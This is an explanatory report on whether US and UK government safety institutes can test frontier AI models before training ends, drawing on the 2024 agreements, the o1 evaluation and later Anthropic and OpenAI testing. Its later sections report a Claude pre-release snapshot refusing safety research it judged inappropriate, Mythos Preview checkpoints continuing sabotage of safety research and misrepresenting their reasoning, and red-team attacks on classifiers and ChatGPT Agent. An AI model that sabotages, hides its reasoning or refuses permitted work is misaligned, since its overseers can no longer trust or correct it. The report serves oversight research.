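# Whether government safety institute testing agreements extend to models before training ends

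## When does training end, and who tests models before release?

Since 2024, the United States and the United Kingdom have had voluntary agreements with AI developers, under which government evaluators test the developers' most capable models. The published terms tie access to a model's release. Developers report sharing some early versions, but no known term guarantees access during training.

The usual wording permits testing before training ends but does not require it. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes such agreements as enabling "government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available". That phrase covers models still in training, but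 it sets no earliest date for access, so a developer could satisfy it by handing over a finished model a week before launch.

### From pre-training to release

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest phase of training, sets the parameters to useful values. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Its error is usually measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. This error is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The resulting model can continue a document convincingly, but it does not reliably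 answer questions or follow instructions.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code works. Much of a model's skill at long, practical tasks comes from this phase.

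Only some safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse, are part of training. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters. Message filters, monitors and account rules are separate from the model, so a developer can add or tighten them after the parameters are fixed. Some developers also make a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

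The developer's staff usually get the model first. A limited release to chosen customers may follow, then public release. Internal use can start during post-training, so a model may be writing code inside the company well before any outside tester sees it.

Throughout training, the system saves checkpoints, also called snapshots, which are copies of the model's parameters at one moment. Developers usually use them to restart a run from the last copy if a machine fails. But a checkpoint is also a working model that someone can load and question, which makes access during training technically possible. "Access during training" here means outside access to a model, its checkpoints or its training records before the developer has finished post-training.

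Only a particular version of a model can be called "finished." A developer can go back to an old checkpoint, post-train it differently and release the result under the same name or a new one. Several products may also descend from one pre-trained model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote about a year after its founding, lists changes after release that may call for fresh testing. Some involve more training, such as fine-tuning for a specific domain. Others, such as connecting the model to web search, can add abilities without changing its parameters. A developer may even open a fine-tuning service that lets customers train the model themselves.

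An agreement that promised access "before training ends" would therefore have to specify which training it meant, and for which version of the model. Release is a public event with a date, which may be partly why the published terms refer to it.

### An invented timeline

In this invented timeline, a developer pre-trains a model from day 1 to day 120 and post-trains it from day 121 to day 180. The developer's staff begin using a version on day 160, and the public gets the model on day 200. An outsider could start testing at any of five points.

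| Day | What exists | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A checkpoint from halfway through pre-training | Whether general ability is growing faster than expected |
| 120 | The complete pre-trained model | What it knows before most refusal training |
| 150 | A checkpoint from halfway through post-training | Which skills and habits reinforcement learning is adding |
| 175 | A near-final model, which may still change | Most of what the released version will do |
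| 190 | The finished model with its safeguards | How the product performs and how well its safeguards hold |

Pre-deployment testing covers any testing before public release, so it includes access on day 60, 120, 150 or 175, during training, as well as access on day 190, after training has ended. When a developer reports that an institute carried out "pre-deployment testing", readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the institute saw an unfinished model.

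### What earlier testing could show

The most obvious reason to want earlier access is that testing takes time. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, each of which can trigger the next. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work, including some attacks by experts. The heaviest tier can take several weeks and may include studies of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help. If "several" means three, all three tiers in turn would take five to seven weeks.

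On the invented timeline, an institute that received the finished model on day 181 would have 19 days to test it before release. It would have to start between day 151 and day 165, in the middle of post-training, to complete the whole sequence by then. These figures are only approximate, because the institute called its tiers a work in progress and better automation has probably shortened some of the steps since. Even so, the institute named tight timelines before deployment as a key challenge.

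Timing also affects how a developer can respond to a bad test result. On day 150 the developer can still change the rest of training, but on day 190 its main options are to add filters, delay the launch or retrain at considerable cost.

Testing a series of checkpoints can also show when during training a model gained an ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator sets the same hacking exercises to five checkpoints, and the model solves 4% of them on day 60, 6% on day 120, 9% on day 140, 41% on day 160 and 44% on day 180. Someone who tested only the finished model would see just the final 44%. The series shows that the jump came between days 140 and 160, and the training records show what the developer did in those 20 days, perhaps a new round of reinforcement learning on security problems. The timing alone would not prove that this round caused the jump. To find out,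 the developer could repeat the 20 days from the day-140 checkpoint without the security problems and compare the results.

The same method works for behaviour, such as a habit of misleading the user. It also bears on the AI Security Institute's early concern that someone might manipulate a system so that it fails particular tests. A finished model could score low because it lacks an ability or because it is not showing it. If an earlier checkpoint scored much higher, the second explanation deserves a closer look, though further training can also reduce the ability itself.

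Some risks arise before release. Staff may already be relying on a model, a thief may copy it, and an agent may do damage during a test. US officials have taken up part of this problem. NIST lists among its publications a set of key practices for handling incidents in "Training and Evaluation".

Early tests mostly underestimate what the finished model can do. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training follows instructions poorly, and it tends to score below its potential because developers usually save the smallest adjustments, which refine the model most, for the end of the run. Evaluators can therefore infer little about the model on day 200 from a poor result on day 60, though they can learn a good deal from a surprisingly strong one.

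The UK institute itself saw the case for testing earlier. It wrote that "a more sophisticated approach" would test at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model passes the previous best "during training or deployment". This was a method the institute aspired to, and it did not commit any developer to supplying the checkpoints.

### The two institutes

Both institutes date from November 2023, when the UK government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute, UK AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or free speech. Its earlier programme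 was somewhat broader and included a team that studied societal impacts, such as whether AI advice is safe and whether models can manipulate people's beliefs.

The American institute is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither institute now had "safety" in its name. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) called CAISI "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. CAISI kept the testing work, and other parts of government take part through a taskforce on national security risks, which drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

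In the autumn of 2026 the US centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). No official notice giving the date or reason has surfaced, but the change was probably made because of an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes how the order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" on their websites and in their reports and letters. NIST last edited its general page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. The centre's new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on 12 October, so the change most likely happened in the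 two weeks after the order.

The centre's new name puts innovation ahead of standards and keeps the letters A and I, which now stand for "Advancing Innovation", whereas simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI, so the subject matter stayed the same. The order also exempts old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), so there is little reason to think that the new vocabulary altered any testing agreement already in force. Both abbreviations are still in use, even on the centre's own page, where its assessment of a Chinese model still carries the name CAISI.

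That page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the centre's evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses rival countries' systems and represents US interests against what the page calls burdensome foreign regulation. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and that in November it had no permanent leader and answered informally to a White House office.

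Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, so a developer that withholds its day-60 checkpoint breaks no rule that either institute can enforce. NIST does not regulate the AI industry, and the US centre's mission is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. The UK institute has no statutory power to demand access, and it has declined to certify models as safe because it considers the science too young to support such a verdict.

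## What did the 2024 agreements promise, and what did the institutes test?

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, so access depends on what each developer has agreed to give. The US institute announced the first American agreements on 29 August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding (MoUs) with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. An MoU is a written statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no legal duty.

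### The wording of the American memoranda

Outsiders know the terms mainly from one sentence in NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST wrote that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" from the company "prior to and following their public release". The rest of the announcement mostly describes the agreements' purposes, chiefly joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and reducing those risks.

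The sentence gives no length for the testing period, so two days before launch would fit the wording as well as two months, although a full round of testing takes weeks. It also doesn't specify a version, so either an unfinished or a finished model would count.

NIST also did not say what form the access would take. In the simplest arrangement, evaluators send prompts over an application programming interface (API), the kind of connection paying customers use, and see only the replies. A developer can give much more, such as a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune, or a copy of the parameters.

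"Major" has no definition either, and NIST did not say who decides whether a model qualifies. This matters because developers often upgrade a model without renaming it. In October 2024 Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name it had used in June. Both institutes tested the new version before its release, so Anthropic and the US institute apparently considered the upgrade important enough to qualify.

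The US institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models". This gives some reason to expect early access, because such feedback is most useful before training ends. But a developer can also apply the advice to its next model, so the plan does not imply access during training.

The companies' statements were no more precise about timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" in a post quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark spoke of testing "before widespread deployment", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Clark's phrase is slightly looser than NIST's, since a model can reach selected customers well before it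 is widely used.

The announcement does not specify what would happen if a company refused access. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that NIST had not named an enforcement mechanism or a consequence for ignoring a test result, and had not defined which findings would call for action. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the memoranda with SB 1047, a California safety bill that carried penalties and was then awaiting the governor's decision. Altman had said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which TechRepublic took as a dig at the bill. The governor later vetoed the bill.

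### Has anyone published the memoranda?

Neither memorandum appears to be public. Haven noted in September 2024 that the full agreement was unavailable, and no official copy seems to have come out since.

The obvious way to get a copy of an agreement would be a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the known requests sought other records. *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers), a request to NIST on the public-records site MuckRock, sought the paperwork of a research consortium that the US institute ran. In August 2026 the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sent requests to four federal bodies and then sued them. It wanted the text of that summer's new framework for reviewing models before release, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany,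 2026). NIST was not among the four, and by 1 September none of them had produced a record.

The consortium has caused some confusion because NIST did publish a template agreement for its members. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined to work on measurement methods and guidelines, and the template sets the terms of that research. It is separate from the memoranda, and a company could sign it without offering anyone an unreleased model.

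Even a copy of the original agreements would show only what the companies accepted in 2024. In May 2026 NIST announced that the agreements "have been renegotiated", and a spokesperson told reporters that the partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The British government has published more of its documents. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on its website, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those memoranda came after the 2024 tests and cover much besides testing, including the use of AI in public services. In January 2026 an MP had asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Parallel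 Parliament records Narayan's reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, for commercial and security reasons.

### The British basis for access

UK AISI began testing unreleased models before the American memoranda existed. It relied on public promises, most of which were looser than a memorandum.

| Date | Text | Who agreed to it | Signed with developers? | Timing |
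|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Pledges announced by the prime minister | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | No signed text is public | "Early or priority access" |
| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | No, the summit's chair issued it | Before and after deployment |
| April 2024 | US–UK memorandum | The two governments, for their institutes | No | Sets no date for developers |
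| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Companies agreed to a shared list of promises | Before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training" |
| August 2024 | American memoranda | The US institute, with Anthropic and OpenAI separately | Yes | Before and after public release |

In June 2023, before UK AISI existed, then prime minister Rishi Sunak announced the pledges of early access to models in a speech at London Tech Week. He did not say whether "early" meant early in a model's development or only before the public got access.

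The Bletchley statement is more detailed, but it commits companies to less than its reputation suggests. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "acknowledged" that developers have a responsibility to test their systems and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders test them too. These external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The statement calls safety a shared responsibility "across the AI life cycle", which includes training, but it has no clause on access to a model at any stage. In its summary of the whole summit, the UK government went further and reported that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of next-generation models before release.

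The developers were slow to provide the pre-deployment testing they had agreed to at Bletchley. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Clark told Politico that month that such testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". By June, Haven wrote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, while OpenAI had shared models after launch and it was unclear whether it had shared any before.

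Of these texts, only the Seoul commitments mention training directly. In ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Each company therefore does its own assessments and decides when one during training is appropriate. Under the same commitment, companies should also consider the results of outside evaluations, including by their home governments, as appropriate. A company that tested a checkpoint itself without showing it to anyone else would still have kept its promise.

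Another Seoul commitment comes closer to involving governments. Under it, companies should give "trusted actors, including their respective home governments" details that are too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, read the two commitments together and worked out what a company might tell a government before a large training run starts. His list includes the run's expected start and end dates, its computing power, the capabilities the company expects and how staff will watch for surprises during it. It also includes the outside bodies that will test the model and how many weeks or months they will have, which NIST's announcement does not give.

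Belfield argued that advance notice would help institutes have staff ready when training ends. He recognized that companies would likely object, since training dates and computing budgets can reveal release plans and costs to competitors, so he proposed giving the sensitive details to governments without publishing them. However, a government could receive all the information on the list and still have no model to test. The phrase "home governments" is awkward for UK AISI because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, although the wording leaves room for other trusted bodies.

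The US–UK memorandum of April 2024 gave the institutes a way to work together and share results. It did not bind any developer, and the institutes still had to get each model from the company that made it. In November 2024, a minister told senior lawmakers that Britain might continue to rely on voluntary testing (Hersey, 2024, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). The government was planning at the time to give UK AISI a basis in law.

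### How UK AISI worked in October 2024

By October 2024 the British AI Security Institute considered pre-deployment testing part of its normal work. It wrote, "We now work with companies to do pre-deployment testing," and called this a step change in the ability to look ahead at risk. It also hoped to test models at intervals during training, but was not yet doing so.

It chose models that it expected to match or beat the best existing systems, partly by estimating how much computing power had gone into them. Testing had three tiers. Every model would get the automated tests of tier 1. If these suggested that a dangerous ability was stronger than in earlier models, the model would also get the manual tests of tier 2. Tier 3 was for large jumps in ability or worrying results from tier 2.

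The weak point in this system is a false negative in tier 1, where a model scores low in the automated tests for some trivial reason and so never gets the closer examination that would reveal the mistake. The institute named false negatives as an open problem, and the o1 tests later showed that they are more likely when a model is unfinished.

To save time, the institute prepared almost everything before a model arrived. Staff wrote down the methods and drafted the report, leaving gaps for the results. For secrecy, they used one code name for each company and another for each exercise.

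The institute's requirements for good testing went well beyond what any developer had publicly promised. The institute wanted access to both the version intended for release and a helpful-only model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. It also asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers and guarantees that the developer would not record the test questions.

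The institute was considering having evaluators do most of their work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one the developer meant to release, perhaps a late checkpoint. This could have moved testing into the training period. The institute had not settled how similar a proxy would have to be, or how to check that results from it still held for the final model.

### The two Claude tests

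Anthropic gave UK AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch on 20 June 2024. UK AISI shared its results with the US institute under the April memorandum, so the US institute could learn about an unreleased Anthropic model two months before it had an agreement with the company. Neither side seems to have published the length of the access period or the detailed results.

Anthropic's description, "near-final," is ambiguous. If Anthropic later changed the model's parameters, UK AISI had access during training, though only near the end. If it changed only the filters or the instructions that accompany each conversation, training had already ended.

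In their first joint test, the two institutes examined the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to break its safeguards. The US team found that publicly known tricks for getting around refusals mostly worked. Evaluators can only test refusals that a model has already learned, so the version they tested must have had at least some safety training. Neither the date the institutes first got access nor the state of the model's training on that date appears to be public.

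### OpenAI's o1

The institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1 gives much more detail about the version they received. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and released it on 5 December 2024. Before the release, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it during "a limited period of access" and gave OpenAI their first findings. The institutes did not say when the period began or how long it lasted.

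They called their model an "early version" that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release and made mistakes when using tools and formatting its output. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* repeats the warning about tools and adds that a version better suited to using them might do better on many of the tests.

Tool use mattered because many of the tests treated o1 as an agent. The evaluators' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, such as one to list the files on a computer. The program ran the command inside an isolated virtual machine, added the output to the record and prompted the model for the next step. The program could not run a command written in the wrong format, even if the approach was right.

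The institutes tried to compensate by first running the model on a separate set of practice tasks and checking the results for faults unrelated to its ability. Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again. This used up part of an already limited testing period.

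The best-known result comes from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges from four professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. The US institute gave every model ten attempts at each challenge, with at most 100 messages per attempt, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%). The two best comparison models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, each solved 14 (35%).

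The institutes reported uncertainty as a standard error, which for a share *p* of *N* challenges is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)). For o1 this is √(0.45 × 0.55/39), or about 8 percentage points, and for the comparison models it is 7.6 points. Judged by these figures alone, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

Every model attempted the same challenges, so comparing results on each challenge is more informative than comparing averages. o1 solved all 14 challenges that either rival had solved, plus four more. If o1 and a rival that solved all 14 were equally able, all four differences would favour the same model about one time in eight. This is modest evidence that o1 was better, at least at a certain kind of problem. The 18 challenges o1 solved included three, all in cryptography, that no comparison model solved, and o1 solved one of these on all ten attempts. No model solved any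 challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

In UK AISI's hacking tests, o1 scored lower than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the institute considered the gaps within the margin of error. It used 47 challenges, 32 of which experts had written privately so that the answers were less likely to be in the training data. On tasks for a technically skilled person without security experience, o1 solved 79% and Sonnet 90%. On tasks for someone with one to three years in the security profession, o1 solved 36% and Sonnet 46%. The joint report's opening summary gives 46% for both models, but its results section and NIST's summary give 36% for o1.

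In most other tests, o1 scored about the same as the comparison models or lower. In the US test of improving machine-learning programs, it averaged 48% on a scale where 100% is the best human improvement, against 49% for the best comparison model. In UK AISI's software engineering tasks, it scored 50% against 67%. UK AISI did not publish its findings on biology.

UK AISI wrote that time constraints kept it from estimating the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Its hacking tests were automated, and it hoped in future to have experts probe models and to measure how much a model helps real people. Under UK AISI's own tiers, the published work was mostly tier 1, with some of the manual repair that belongs to tier 2.

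### Was OpenAI still training o1?

The words "early version" suggest that the institutes tested the model before training ended, but don't prove it. The missing safeguards are weak evidence because the institutes may have meant either refusal training, which OpenAI would still have had to do, or message filters and monitors, which it could add around a finished model.

The trouble with tools is somewhat better evidence, since developers usually improve tool use through more post-training. But faulty software between the model and the evaluators can cause similar errors, and a developer can fix that software without changing the model's parameters. The joint report also describes the model inconsistently, in one place as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024" and in another as a pre-deployment version that might differ from later ones.

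OpenAI (2024) was more specific about other testers in its system card, the safety report it published with the model. Its outside red teamers, people it had asked to look for dangerous behaviour, had access during training. From October to early December, they used snapshots of o1 "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity". In a separate paragraph, OpenAI wrote only that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model". It did not say whether this was one of those snapshots.

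Post-training probably continued during at least part of the institutes' testing, since other outsiders were receiving changing snapshots that autumn. To confirm this, someone would have to publish which checkpoint the institutes tested and when OpenAI stopped changing the released model's parameters.

### Why an unfinished model can score too low

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, tested an "earlier checkpoint" of o1 and had similar trouble. With METR's simplest agent program, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the program, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than the other model had done with the simple program and roughly matched people who had two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures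 to use the tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats o1 had learned in training.

Spurious failures can make a model's score too low. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks and fails 60, so it scores 40%. If 70% of the failures are spurious, problems such as formatting errors spoiled 42 attempts. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, so the model's real success rate could be anywhere between 40% and 82%. More training on the tool format might reveal most of the difference within days, without teaching the model anything new about the tasks.

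OpenAI's hacking tests show that the problem can persist even when a model is nearly ready. A near-final version of o1 with safeguards solved 13% of professional-level challenges, while the older o1-preview solved 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap across its hacking tests largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The US institute had found that o1 did better than o1-preview on Cybench, but it used different challenges, a different agent program and a different version of o1.

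Missing safeguards can instead raise a score, because a model that refuses less will attempt hacking tasks that the public version might turn down. That is why UK AISI asked for helpful-only models. The early o1 was not described as helpful-only, so its scores may reflect some refusals as well as the faulty tool use.

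## How early did access begin in 2025 and 2026, and what form did it take?

OpenAI never made clear which version of o1 the institutes tested, so that case does not show whether they tested a model still in training. Accounts from 2025 and 2026, especially those about Anthropic, are more informative. By 2026 UK AISI was receiving "early checkpoints" of Claude models, in at least one case probably before post-training had ended. It sent these models prompts and read the replies, but apparently never held a copy of their parameters. There is less public evidence about CAISI, and most of it concerns safeguards.

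### Unfinished models or unfinished safeguards?

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with the institutes. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both institutes had received access to its systems "at various stages of model development". Read literally, the phrase includes stages before training ended.

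The post's examples are narrower, and most concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are AI models that read the messages going to and from Claude and block those that look dangerous. Both institutes evaluated several versions of these classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. They found a range of weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness. But classifiers are separate from the model they protect, so an institute could have tested several early ones with a finished version of Claude.

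Anthropic also supplied models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. The post calls the easy targets "base models", which here most likely means models without safeguards, though the term often means models fresh from pre-training. Anthropic could produce a model without safeguards by switching off a finished model's classifiers.

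The helpful-only models are slightly better evidence of early access. Developers post-train a helpful-only model separately, so its parameters differ from the released model's, and it may come from an earlier checkpoint. But Anthropic could make one at any time, including after release. The institutes used these models to measure capabilities and to judge how harmful the answers were without safeguards.

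The other things Anthropic shared had little to do with training. Classifier scores showed testers how suspicious the classifier had rated a message, and therefore whether a failed attack had come close to working. Internal documents covered the safeguards' design, their known weaknesses and the detailed rules on forbidden content. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

All of these examples could involve unfinished safeguards around a finished model. Only Anthropic's general phrase "various stages" suggests access to unfinished models, and Anthropic may have meant only testing before and after release. Later evidence makes it more likely that UK AISI had access to unfinished models, but does not make this more likely for CAISI.

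According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. These included the safeguards for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The work continued until both products were released, ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

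For this work, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the monitors, the AI models that check conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that testers could examine one layer at a time, and it disabled the system that would have banned their accounts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that are not public, but does not specify what stage of training the models had reached.

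The work began in May, about three months before GPT-5's release, so OpenAI may well have still been training GPT-5 at the time. UK AISI may not have been using that model, however, because OpenAI described the collaboration as continuous and not tied to any one launch, and the first prototypes may have protected an older model. Some of UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to do further training, but on its classifiers rather than the model itself.

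CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent after its release, although OpenAI had given CAISI early access that helped it understand how the system was built. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and a way to combine them with an attack on the agent's behaviour. The full attack succeeded about half the time and could have given an intruder control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, but the early access had not been enough to catch the flaws before launch.

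### Who received OpenAI's "early model checkpoints"?

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reported that outsiders had tested "early model checkpoints", or unfinished versions of its models, before deployment. The company dates this practice back to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside assessors received early checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own test results and models with fewer safeguards. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for signs of scheming or deliberate underperformance.

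These assessors were independent organisations such as METR and SecureBio, which measures biological risks. OpenAI mentions CAISI and UK AISI only in a list of other work that runs "alongside" the third-party assessments. The post shows that OpenAI could arrange early checkpoint access before release, with contracts and security controls, when it considered the access necessary, but it is not evidence that either institute received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.

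The private assessors also received early checkpoints only as an exception. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are "intended to be public or production-ready", and provides deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Sample contract terms in the post treat as confidential any unreleased models, including snapshots, and any findings from them. An assessor needs OpenAI's written approval to publish. If the institutes accept similar terms, they may have tested checkpoints they cannot mention.

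### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5

UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 involved at least two unreleased versions. The resulting report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The researchers put the model in a simulated company, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human colleagues and made up the output of the software tools. The tested model received tasks such as writing training data for another AI model or choosing a monitor to watch it. They varied the purpose and method of the work, whether it would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone.

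The main results came from "a pre-release snapshot" of Opus 4.5. The team had already interacted with an earlier checkpoint and used what it saw to choose test topics likely to provoke unusual behaviour, such as research on making models less inclined to preserve themselves. The team found no sabotage, but the snapshot often refused to help with research it considered inappropriate.

That snapshot was probably close to the finished model. For one comparison, the researchers used the released Opus 4.5 instead because of "availability issues". They considered this reasonable because the two versions had given very similar results on related measures of how well a model could tell an evaluation from real use. This is weaker evidence about other behaviour, such as refusals. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account from November 2025, also calls the version a pre-release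 snapshot without dating it.

Access varied between developers in the same study. UK AISI could read the full chain of thought of the Claude models but not that of GPT-5, although OpenAI had shown GPT-5's reasoning to several private assessors.

The evidence of access during training is stronger for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes outside tests of two successive "unreleased checkpoints" without naming the testers. The testers were almost certainly from UK AISI, judging by the results of an unusual experiment.

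In this experiment, another model writes the beginning of an act of sabotage. The researchers cut the record off partway through and give it to the tested model as if it were that model's own earlier work. The tested model can then report the problem, repair it or continue the sabotage. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview actively continued it in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%. Two older models did so less often, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

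UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* also reports 7%, 3% and 4% for the same three models and confirms that the institute tested Mythos Preview before release. Both documents report that when Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of cases.

Mythos Preview's measured rate of continuing sabotage fell from 12% at the earlier checkpoint to 7% at the later one. Testing only the later checkpoint would have shown that the model continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, but not that the rate had been higher. Anthropic's summary does not give the number of attempts, so some of the drop could be chance. It also does not identify what changed between the checkpoints.

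### Had Anthropic finished training?

A developer can hand over an old checkpoint after training has ended, so outside testing of an early checkpoint does not prove that access began early. But several details suggest that outsiders tested Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still changing it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The final version behaved better than earlier ones in several of the company's tests, including tests of reckless and deceptive actions, so post-training probably continued after February.

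Anthropic also wrote that it regretted being unable to give the final model to Andon Labs, a private company that had tested an earlier version. This suggests that at least some outside testing started before the final version was ready. If UK AISI received its two checkpoints as Anthropic produced them, it had access during training. That is the most natural explanation for why it tested two unreleased versions, but Anthropic has not published the delivery dates needed to confirm it.

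All of this access probably came during post-training. UK AISI's tests require a model that can follow long instructions and use software tools, so on the invented timeline the evidence fits day 150 or day 175 much better than day 60.

Even access on day 175 could be late for testing whether a model would sabotage its developer from within, because that risk begins when staff start giving the model real work. For Mythos Preview, that happened on 24 February. For the first time, Anthropic held its own 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. If UK AISI's first results arrived after internal use began, they could have led Anthropic to restrict or withdraw the model, but they could not have informed the decision to start using it.

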